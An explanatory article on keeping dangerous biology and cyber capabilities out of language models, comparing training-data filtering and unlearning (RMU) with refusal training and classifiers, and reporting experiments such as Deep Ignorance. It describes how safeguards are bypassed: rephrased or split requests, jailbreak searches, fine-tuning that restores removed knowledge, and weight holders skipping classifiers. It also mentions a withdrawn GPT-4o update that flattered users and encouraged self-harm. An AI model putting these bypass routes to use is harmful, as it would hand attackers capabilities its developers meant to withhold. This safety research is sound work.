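# Removing dangerous capabilities during training versus blocking them afterwards

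## What removal and blocking each change in a model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn some abilities that their developers would not want everyone to have. A model that writes good software can usually find security flaws in software too, and a model trained on the biological literature learns virology along with botany. Some developers want to offer such a model to the public but fear that it could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Broadly, they can try to remove the dangerous capabilities during training or block them afterwards.

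Capability removal aims to make the model unable to do the dangerous thing. Developers change the training data, the training tasks or the weights (the billions of numbers, also called parameters, that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs). Post-hoc blocking leaves the ability in place and aims to stop people from using it, mostly by training the model to refuse and running automatic filters around it.

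*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, uses finer categories than removal and blocking. It has separate headings for capability limitation, behavioural alignment (mainly refusals), detection and intervention (mainly classifiers), access control, and help for outside defenders. For most practical purposes, though, the important distinction is whether the model still has the ability afterwards.

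### The stages at which a developer can act

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and a procedure slightly adjusts the weights to improve each prediction. Nobody picks out individual skills to teach. Commercial developers publish little about this stage, so the best-documented example comes from a non-profit, the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute trained a family of models whose data, code and intermediate versions are all public. Pretraining the larger model took 5.5 trillion tokens and about 44 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors.

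A developer can try to remove a capability before training begins by filtering the data, which means deleting or masking selected documents or tokens. This is risky because the developer may discover that the filter was bad only after the training run is over, and then have to start again (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

Mid-training comes next. The model still predicts the next token, but on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text, rich in mathematics, code and worked questions. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, call it a bridge between the general stage and the specialised ones, and note that developers keep a good share of ordinary text in the mix so that the model does not lose what it has already learned. Meta's Llama 3 used 70 per cent old mixture and 30 per cent new material.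 People use the term loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, typically shorter than the former and longer than the latter. For Olmo 3, it took a day and a half and consisted of two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, which the team then merged. A coding model trains on concentrated technical material at this stage, so its developer has a second chance to decide how much of that material concerns attacks.

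Post-training is everything that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts an exercise, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The exercise might be a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, a piece of code that must pass its tests, or a practice computer to break into. Training a model on thousands of break-in exercises teaches it to attack computers, so leaving them out is a form of removal, even though it takes no documents out of the training data.

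Refusal training also happens in post-training and uses much the same methods. Developers collect requests the model should decline, pair them with suitable refusals, and train on the pairs. They then refine the result using ratings from people or other AI systems. For computer security, Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the example of experts comparing two answers about a database attack, one that details the technique and one that explains the attack so that a reader can prevent it. At this stage, developers can also attempt unlearning, which is further training meant to erase knowledge the model already has.

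Classifiers are applied last and are separate from the model. Once the model is running on the developer's servers, they label each request or answer as permitted or not. Some are general language models given a written instruction to look for harm, and others are smaller models trained only for this task. The linear probe, which needs the least computation, takes as input the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing a reply. When a classifier flags an exchange, the service can withhold the answer, end the session or send the exchange to a human reviewer.

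### Capability, willingness and access

The terms capability, willingness and access help to distinguish these measures. Capability is what a model can do, using what its weights contain, when a skilled person tries to get its best performance. Willingness is how readily the model does those things when asked. The term describes a pattern in the outputs and implies nothing about feelings. Access is whether a particular person's request reaches the model and the answer reaches that person.

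Removal reduces a model's dangerous capabilities, refusal training makes the model less willing to use them, and classifiers restrict users' access to them. Capability, willingness and access are separate, so any one can be missing while the others are present. *Deep Ignorance*, an article from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that builds open models, gives the example of a model that knows nothing about bomb-making and so is of little use to a bomber even if it never refuses a question. Refusal training does the reverse, producing a model that refuses but keeps the knowledge. Frontier Model Forum concedes that its members' current safety training methods change surface behaviour and leave the underlying capabilities as they were.

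Whether a method counts as removal or blocking depends on what the developer intends, and the result may differ. A developer may use an unlearning procedure to remove a capability and end up with a model that still has it but is worse at showing it. Only testing can determine which has happened. Removal may also be partial, because a capability like "writing exploits" draws on general programming, knowledge of particular systems, and the tendency to keep trying until something works, and a developer may have removed only some of these.

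### One request in three systems

Suppose a widely used web server has a flaw, and its makers have published a warning and a patch. A user asks an AI system to write an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw to make the server do something its owner did not allow.

If the model never learned how to turn a software flaw into an attack, it answers in its usual tone, without a refusal or warning. The answer may be a fair general account of the flaw, code that does not run, or code that looks right but fails against a real server. A beginner might not notice for some time that the code doesn't work. The model still has ordinary programming skill and perhaps a good deal of knowledge about web servers, but a cleverly worded request cannot bring out a skill it never learned. The user can still paste in the published warning, the patch and somebody else's analysis. The Frontier Model Forum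 names this as a standing weakness of capability limitation, because knowledge kept out of training can come back through the prompt or later fine-tuning.

A model trained to decline a request for an exploit refuses in its own words, often offering something safer, such as an explanation of the flaw and instructions for installing the patch. The ability to write the exploit is still in the weights. Training has changed the model's response to this wording of the request, but another wording may produce a different response. Users have sometimes got their answer by rephrasing the request, splitting it into harmless-looking steps, or embedding it in another context.

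Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes automated classifiers that check every request to Claude Fable 5.2 and its two predecessors. A request to build an exploit normally goes to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes it back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

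*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows the reply software developers get when a request they send directly to Fable is blocked. It is a short record that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping and "cyber" as the category. The model's own refusals give the same reason, so a program has to check the category to tell which classifier, if any, blocked the request. If the block comes partway through an answer and the developer has set up the fallback, the text already sent stays and Opus continues from there.

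The block does not change Fable's weights. The model can still do whatever it could do with a server flaw before, but the user doesn't receive the answer. The same model will still write excellent code for someone else. The block can also affect people with legitimate requests. Anthropic describes these safeguards as intentionally broad and tells users with routine security tasks to expect frequent switches. In practice, developers combine the methods. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that the company trained to refuse clearly malicious requests and also monitored with classifiers.

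### What the user holds

The discussion so far has assumed a prompt-only user, who sends requests and reads answers through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests). This user can reword a question, spread it over several accounts or attach documents, but has no access to the model's weights. The developer sees the traffic and can retrain a classifier, close an account or withdraw a model. Casper and colleagues recall that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and restored the previous version, after outsiders found the update too flattering and prone to encourage self-harm.

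A fine-tuning user can do more, because they can change the weights without possessing them. Some developers let customers upload examples, then train a separate copy of the model on them and run it on the developer's own machines. This training can weaken the refusals the model learned earlier, even by accident when the examples are harmless. It can also restore a removed capability if the customer has suitable material to teach it. The developer still controls the servers, so its classifiers keep working. It can also screen the uploaded examples and compare the model before and after training.

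The weight holder has the model file and can train the model on anything, edit its parameters directly and run the result unmonitored. Most weight holders downloaded an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public. A thief who copied the weights of a closed model, which its developer keeps on controlled servers, would be in the same position. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their makers keep the training data and training process private. Olmo 3 is one of the exceptions.

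A classifier is not a lasting safeguard against people who hold a model's weights, because it is a separate program that they can choose not to run on their own computers. It works on a closed model because the developer's servers send every request through it. A linear probe reads the model's internal activations, but it too is an attachment that the user can leave off. Tse and colleagues still recommend publishing such tools alongside the weights, which helps prevent accidents, deters unskilled users, and gives honest companies something to build on. Except perhaps for deterring unskilled users, these benefits depend on users wanting to run the tools.

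Blocking works as long as a model's weights stay private, so a developer can keep it working longer by delaying their publication. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Publication cannot be undone, and Casper and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting OpenAI's retreat over GPT-4o with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, but the existing copies would remain. Encrypted weights that run only with the developer's permission might one day give developers control over published copies, though nobody has yet demonstrated them on a leading model.

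The size of the largest open models gives some protection for now, since running and retraining them takes expensive hardware and skilled people. This protection is limited because one well-equipped group can strip the safeguards and share the modified model with everyone else.

Once a model's weights are open, the only safeguards left are those the developer built into the weights. Tse and colleagues put most trust in removal at the source, because no downstream user can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. But someone who holds the weights can still teach the model that capability afresh, and Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. A method's protection against weight holders is therefore best measured by how much data, computing and expertise they need to restore the capability, compared with what they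 would need to get the same help elsewhere.

### Dual-use

The request for an exploit could also come from a hospital's security engineer who installed the patch last night and wants to know whether it works. The wording could be identical to a criminal's. In its guidance on trusted access, OpenAI counts exploit development as a legitimate use when it takes place in an authorised environment, along with penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both protection and attack.

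Biology has the same difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of training data on biological sequences and pathogens. Such data can help a model assist with vaccine development and understanding disease, but the same abilities could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic's classifiers divert a large fraction of dual-use biology requests away from Fable, and the company currently advises against using Fable for professional biological research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends this strict approach on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic.

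Removing a dual-use capability takes it from both the hospital engineer and the criminal. Refusal training depends on what the conversation contains, and anyone can claim to work for a hospital. Classifiers that read the same text have the same problem. Frontier Model Forum observes that distinguishing malicious from defensive use often requires knowing who is asking and what the target is. But a classifier is separate from the model, so a developer can relax it only for customers whose identity and purpose have been checked.

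Removal leaves no switch in the weights for turning the capability back on for trusted users. EleutherAI suggests a partial substitute for closed models: train without the dual-use material, keep it in a database, and give the model access to it only when a trusted user is asking. This works only if the model can use information in its prompt that was missing from its training. Anyone with the weights and the right documents could then supply the missing information in the same way.

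## Filtering the training data

The earliest way for a developer to remove a capability is to filter the text the model learns from. Developers already filter toxic language and private data out of web text, and several say they also filter out material about weapons. EleutherAI looked at those statements in 2025 and found that none included the method, the amount removed or the effect on the model.

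Three published experiments do give such details. EleutherAI ran *Deep Ignorance* with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single words and phrases and kept the rest of each document.

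### A filtering pipeline, step by step

A filter needs a definition of what to remove, and "dangerous biology" is too vague for a program to apply. EleutherAI took its definition from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote them to cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself, such as how researchers rebuild viruses from genetic sequences. The same experts had collected 24,453 scientific papers on these topics and another 66,360 on general biology. EleutherAI calls the target "biothreat proxy knowledge" and admits that it did not address the grey areas a real developer would have to settle. Decisions about what to include can be quite arbitrary. Rathi and Radford, who filtered medicine, counted virology and human physiology as medical but left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy.

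The next step is to label examples for the filter to learn from. EleutherAI's labelled texts were almost all scientific papers, but the same facts also appear on the web in lectures, news stories and exam questions. So the team used one language model to rewrite papers in those three forms and another to label about 75,000 ordinary web documents. This brought the filter's training set to 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them on the unwanted subject.

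Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they made their own by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer both harmful and harmless science questions. The classifier that did best on these generated documents did badly on real ones. When the team used it as a second check behind another classifier, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than a model trained with no filtering. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the generated answers.

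EleutherAI's pretraining set held about 410 million documents. Running even a small neural network over all of them takes a lot of compute, so the first pass is a plain keyword search. A language model extracted technical terms from the target papers, and a second round of prompting removed the irrelevant ones, leaving 6,178. Some, such as "filoviruses", are specific, but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", appear in a great deal of harmless writing. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training set, as about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents did.

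A trained classifier can check the rest. EleutherAI fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that reads a passage as a whole, to estimate the probability that a text is about the unwanted subject. It scores long documents in chunks, and one high-scoring chunk is enough to remove the whole document.

The classifier outputs a probability, so developers must choose a threshold above which to remove a document. EleutherAI chose 0.0105, so the filter removes any document with at least a 1-in-95 chance, according to the classifier, of being on the unwanted subject. This removed about 5 per cent of the mid-training data. Another version used a threshold of 0.5 and removed only 2 per cent.

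Finally, the developer trains a new model from scratch on the remaining data. To measure the filter's effect, the developer must also train an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data. Each of EleutherAI's runs took about five days on 128 graphics processors. A team can adjust a threshold in seconds, but it needs another run of this kind to see the effect on the model.

### Missed documents and false positives

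Recall is the share of unwanted documents that a filter catches, and precision is the share of the documents it flags that are unwanted. On EleutherAI's test set, the keyword list had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent, so it missed about one unwanted document in fifty, and more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

The model learns from any dangerous document that the filter misses. How much this matters depends on how many documents get through and how much the model can learn from each. Rathi and Radford tested the effect of classification errors by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. Raising the error rate slightly from there made filtering much less effective, but further increases made less difference once the rate was high. They also worry that a sufficiently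 capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through.

False positives remove harmless text, mostly on subjects close to the unwanted one. EleutherAI's keyword list alone would remove 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents, or about 34 million. Adding the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 reduces this to 0.94 per cent. The classifier therefore rates roughly eight out of nine documents that the keyword list rejects as more likely harmless than not.

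EleutherAI deliberately accepted false positives to keep missed documents to a minimum. It had good reason to, because a developer can partly make up for false positives. In one version, the team replaced the removed documents with others that contained blocked terms but had passed the classifier, so the model still saw about as much science as before. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still make a useful filter if the threshold is low enough to catch nearly everything, because a large model can relearn the harmless material from whatever remains. But their more aggressive filters made the models worse across the board.

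### What the Deep Ignorance models knew

EleutherAI trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion of web text in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training. These are small models, and the team stopped once the unfiltered one got about half of the WMDP biology questions right. For the "strong filter" model, the team filtered the data in both stages with the keyword list alone. For the "weak filter" model, they did the same in pretraining but added the classifier in mid-training, which cut the share of mid-training documents removed from 9.4 to 5 per cent.

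The original WMDP biology test needed repairs because always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, when guessing should score 25. EleutherAI therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone, and kept 868. It also ran a harder version that never shows the model the four options together. The tester measures the probability the model gives each answer separately and counts the most probable as its choice. Guessing also scores 25 per cent on this version.

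| Training data | Biothreat questions, options shown (%) | Biothreat questions, options hidden (%) | MMLU, general knowledge (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did better when the options were shown. The weak-filter model scored 9 points above chance, half the unfiltered model's lead of 18. EleutherAI suspects that models get some of these points through test-taking tricks that work without knowing the subject. It ruled out the possibility that the filtered model was simply bad at multiple choice because the filter had removed too many practice questions. Training on nearly 100,000 more multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered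 models by about two points each.

Filtering did little damage to scores on the general tests. The strong filter lowered the average by half a point, and the weak filter appeared to raise it. Most of that gain came from a single test, predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose by seven points. There is no obvious reason why removing virology papers would improve this, so scores probably vary a good deal between training runs. That variation would also make a small side effect of filtering hard to detect.

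### Fine-tuning attacks and documents in the prompt

For an open-weight model, the important question is how hard it is to put the knowledge back. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after pretraining, failed within a few hundred steps (updates of the weights) of adversarial fine-tuning, and often much sooner. EleutherAI fine-tuned its models on the papers that defined the unwanted subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest comparable attack it could find in earlier work was 3,000 steps.

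Filtering's protection lasted more than ten times longer than that of circuit breaking, a method related to unlearning that scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject. In a milder test, the team fine-tuned each model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though the text was unrelated to biological weapons. The filtered models' biothreat scores did not change, presumably because there was little hidden knowledge to recover.

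This is strong evidence that filtering removes capabilities more thoroughly than the alternatives did, but some accounts overstate the result. The University of Oxford (2025) announced that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The study's lead author is more careful and writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that fine-tuning can improve the model's performance. The attack also took only about 17 hours on two processors, roughly 0.2 per cent of the processor time used to train one of the models. A determined group could use far more, and EleutherAI itself says that tests like these only put a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

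EleutherAI then measured the main weakness of filtering, which is that a model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the unwanted set, then tested its models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking helped because it interferes with the subject wherever it comes up, and models with both protections resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of protections withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

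EleutherAI argues that a model adds little by finding information with a search tool, because the person using it could find the same information. That seems right for a single fact in a single abstract, which is all the test covered. Its questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert with the abstract at hand, so it shows only that the filtered models can still pick out facts from a text they are given. Tests on a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't settle whether a much stronger model could gather scattered papers and work out a usable procedure from them.

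EleutherAI also tried teaching the model false biology, hoping that this would displace correct knowledge. It had a language model rewrite the unwanted papers with plausible errors, then mixed the altered versions into the mid-training data. This slowed relearning slightly on one test, but on others it often raised the filtered model's score. The team guesses that the altered papers still taught the model enough vocabulary to pick likely answers.

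Filtering seems to work much better for removing facts than for removing behaviours. EleutherAI tested another group's small model, trained on data without toxic and harmful text, and found it only slightly harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than an unfiltered one. The filtered model was also easier to mislead with a series of examples in the prompt. EleutherAI argues that a model needs particular documents to learn how a virus replicates, but can pick up rudeness, or a readiness to go along with a request, from almost anything. Consistent with this, *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that some image generators produced unsafe pictures even when a labelling program had found no unsafe images in their training data. Later fine-tuning on only safe images increased the share of unsafe pictures, in one case from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent.

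### Anthropic's experiment on weapons data

Chen and colleagues compared six ways to detect CBRN material, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet about each document. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining set, so they fine-tuned a much smaller language model on labelled examples and ran it on every document, without a keyword search first. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

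At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They describe this 2.9-point drop as a 33 per cent reduction because they measure accuracy relative to random guessing, which they say would score 25 per cent on these four-option questions. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8 points above, so the filter removed one third of the model's advantage over guessing.

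Counting only accuracy above chance is sensible, because a model shouldn't get credit for lucky guesses. But by this measure, two thirds of the knowledge remained. The percentage is also rather uncertain, because the model's accuracy was only slightly above chance to begin with. Each accuracy figure has a margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are independent standard errors, the true reduction could easily be five or six percentage points higher or lower than 33%.

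By the same calculation, EleutherAI's weak filter removed half of the model's accuracy above chance when the answer options were shown, and most of it when they were hidden. The comparison is loose because the question sets, models and definitions all differ. EleutherAI removed a broad area of virology and related biology, while Chen and colleagues targeted text their classifier labelled as harmful. Chen and colleagues also did not test how much of the lost capability could be restored by fine-tuning or by a prompt containing the missing information. This is the most important test for open-weight models, and they leave it to future work.

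### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Both experiments kept or dropped whole documents, which is wasteful if only part of a document is unwanted. For example, an article on growing vegetables without soil may mention in passing that sterile conditions prevent salmonella. A filter that removes medical documents must either keep the medical remark or lose the gardening advice. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18 per cent of their web documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Many of the documents it did not flag also had some medical content.

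An alternative is to keep the document and filter individual tokens. Loss masking, the milder version, leaves the medical words in the model's input but never trains the model to predict them. Removal, the stricter version, also replaces each medical word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal makes the text less coherent, but with masking the model may still learn something from the medical words.

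Labelling single tokens by hand would take too long, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 features related to medicine. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of them, and the label can then spread to neighbouring tokens, so that the filter marks all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They then trained a smaller classifier on these labels. It uses the context on both sides of each token, because "virus" might refer to virology or to computer security.

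Rathi and Radford used medicine as a test case because their models, which range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, are too small to have dangerous abilities to remove. Models of this size can learn some medicine, and established exams can measure it. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which a good filter should leave alone. This relationship stands in for the one between weapons knowledge and ordinary life science, though nobody knows how well.

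The best-known result is a "7,000-fold compute slowdown". The slowdown is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the smaller amount an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical articles. Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token. It falls steadily as training compute grows, close to a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales, and the line for unfiltered models gives the smaller amount. For the largest models with token removal, the slowdown was more than 7,000, so they predict medical text about as well as unfiltered models trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30.

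The exact figure of one seven-thousandth deserves some caution because it seems to rely on extrapolating beyond the main range of models. Compute in a series like this grows roughly with the square of model size, so the 61-million-parameter model used about one nine-hundredth as much as the largest, and an unfiltered model using one seven-thousandth as much would be even smaller. It is more certain that both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, because extra compute improved medical loss more slowly in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones.

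Other tests also indicated a real loss of ability. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On common health questions, the token-filtered models were ten to twenty times less likely to answer correctly, and one attributed botulism to bullying and social media.

The slowdown also doesn't measure how much compute an attacker would need, because an attacker starts with the finished model and fine-tunes it on medical text, which takes far less compute than repeating the pretraining. Rathi and Radford measured how many medical tokens models with 1.8 billion parameters needed to catch up with the unfiltered model. Compared with a model that had gone through RMU, a leading unlearning method, models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many tokens, those trained with masking 3 times as many and those trained with removal 13 times as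 many. Larger models lose more from filtering, but they also need a smaller proportion of their pretraining compute to recover, whatever the method.

Token filtering slightly lowered scores on questions about biology, which is related to medicine, but had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. In a separate comparison of 521-million-parameter models, it reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. Researchers filtered tokens instead of whole documents to limit such side effects.

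The models trained with token removal learned to refuse health questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model, without refusing much else, whereas the document-filtered model also refused a large share of harmless questions. The success of token removal was surprising because many researchers had expected that a model lacking knowledge of a subject would be hard to teach to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models were distinguishing familiar text from unfamiliar text. These models could separate medicine from everything else but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set different rules for the two.

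The effect was about ten times weaker when the researchers began filtering 40 per cent of the way through training rather than at the start. A developer who filters only the mid-training data should therefore not expect the same result as one who filters from the start.

### Side effects and compute compared

In all three experiments, any damage appeared mainly in neighbouring subjects. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss at their chosen threshold, but when they filtered more aggressively, chemistry and biology scores fell first. Mathematics scores moved up and down without a clear pattern. EleutherAI's strong filter lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, by 1.7 points, while its weak filter had almost no effect. Token filtering had a small but visible effect on biology. These tests use exam questions, mostly at school or university level. None of the experiments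 tested whether the model would still be useful to a working virologist, who would surely notice the difference first.

Filtering takes little computation. EleutherAI puts its most thorough version at 0.83 per cent of the arithmetic operations used in training. About half of that went on having a language model write extra examples for the classifier, a step that need not grow with the training set. The share of processor time was higher. The filtering run occupied 80 processors for a day and a half, nearly a fifth of the processor time for training one model, though one run can serve several models.

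Chen and colleagues give no figure, but their classifier processed every document, so it probably used a larger share of the compute than if a keyword search had narrowed the documents first. Rathi and Radford's classifier must also process every token. As a rule of thumb, processing a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. Their 224-million-parameter classifier would therefore add about 4 per cent to the compute needed to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model, and about 0.1 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter model.

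Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it gives everyone the same fixed set of capabilities. EleutherAI's proposed separate database for trusted users is one way around this. Rathi and Radford suggest another for closed models, in which the developer trains the public version on filtered data, then teaches a copy the missing material for approved users. This should cost much less than training two models from scratch. It relies on the missing knowledge being easy for the developer to restore but hard for an outsider. The developer's main advantage is having the removed text and plenty of computing power.

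### Later studies and the gap in cybersecurity

*DETER*, published in late 2026, makes the resistance to fine-tuning look less certain. It too uses medicine as a stand-in, with models of up to about a billion parameters. It compares filtering with suppression, in which the developer uses the removed text during pretraining to push the model away from predicting it. At the largest size, the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel. The suppressed model needed about 2.1 million tokens, which is still a very small amount.

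That is thousands of times fewer than the 300 million tokens in EleutherAI's attack. The two studies measure different things, which may explain much of the gap. *DETER* measures how much training a model needs to predict medical prose as well as before, and a model might learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers quickly without learning many facts. EleutherAI's questions test facts. Its models were also nearly seven times larger. Still, *DETER*'s test is also a reasonable way to measure how much training it takes to undo a filter, so 300 million tokens is not the only credible estimate.

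Developers have taken filtering furthest in biology, especially for models that learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering the safeguard of choice for these models. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Sequences are easier to filter than web pages in one respect, because they usually come with a record of the organism they belong to.

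Filtering varies among developers of general language models and is hard to check. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o when it trained its open-weight model. However, OpenAI's results with filtering were negative, and O'Brien finds them hard to reconcile with his own and Anthropic's. Casper and colleagues conclude that success may depend on implementation details, which companies tend not to publish. Some developers have not yet built filters like OpenAI's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content from a new model's pretraining text, but leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future.

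Cybersecurity is the largest gap. None of the three main experiments tried to remove knowledge of hacking, and EleutherAI even used a collection of texts on offensive cybersecurity as examples of what its biology classifier should keep. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, given how much it overlaps with defence. A virology filter can at least search for the names of viruses, but an explanation of a software flaw may use the same words and code whether the writer wants to exploit it or fix it. One released model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was trained on data from which cyberattack material had been removed, and a later section covers how much ability remained.

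## Unlearning and isolating a capability in the weights

Unlike filtering, unlearning starts from a finished model, which the developer trains a little further to remove unwanted knowledge. Gradient routing falls between the two. The model trains on the dangerous text, but the training procedure confines what the model learns from it to a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes at the end.

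### RMU and its two-part loss

The best-known unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), came with the WMDP questions that EleutherAI and Anthropic later used to test their filters. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. They introduced RMU, which they first called CUT, to show that a developer could lower a model's score on such questions without ruining the model.

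RMU needs two collections of text. The forget set represents the knowledge to remove. For biology, it contained the papers that the WMDP questions were based on. For cybersecurity, it contained passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that a language model had rated as detailed material on attacks. The retain set represents everything the model should keep, and consisted of ordinary Wikipedia text.

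The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to minimise this quantity:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Both terms compare the activations of the two copies at one chosen layer. The forget loss is the average, over the forget set, of

‖new activations − (old activations + c × v)‖²

where v is a direction in the space of possible activations and c sets how far to push. Minimising it moves the model's internal representation of, say, a virology paper away from where it used to be. The retain loss is the average, over the retain set, of

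‖new activations − old activations‖²

which penalises any change in how the model represents ordinary text. The weight α sets the balance between the two. If it is too low, the whole model degrades, and if it is too high, the model forgets nothing.

In the first version, v was the difference between the model's activations when a prompt called it a novice at a topic and when a prompt called it an expert. In the later, cruder version, training pushes the activations towards a random direction, according to *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). In both versions, the later layers receive activations they can't use whenever the text is about the unwanted subject. The procedure adjusts only three layers, so it takes very little compute compared with training a model.

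The first results looked very good. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent on the biology questions and from 42.9 to 24.9 per cent on the cybersecurity questions. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on either set. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell by only 1.5 points, and the loss was concentrated in neighbouring subjects. Zephyr's score on MMLU's ordinary virology questions dropped from 52.4 to 22.9 per cent, while its college biology score hardly changed. A larger model, Yi-34B, fell from 84 to 46 per cent on basic computer security.

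The choice of retain set helps to explain this. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as the retain set, but unlearning worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because similar text retaught the model the unwanted material. Since they then used only Wikipedia text, the loss did not distinguish a textbook chapter on viruses from a paper on enhancing them. They thought unlearning was more promising for biology than for cybersecurity, because some knowledge about biological weapons is of little use to anyone but attackers, while most security knowledge is also useful to defenders.

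They also checked whether the knowledge was still inside the model. Linear probes trained on the treated models' activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak search, tested on only one prompt per subject, broke the original Yi-34B's refusals in under 50 steps but still got gibberish from the treated version after 2,500. But when they fine-tuned a treated 7-billion-parameter model on cybersecurity text, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They acknowledged this and recommended the method for closed models, whose users cannot freely retrain them.

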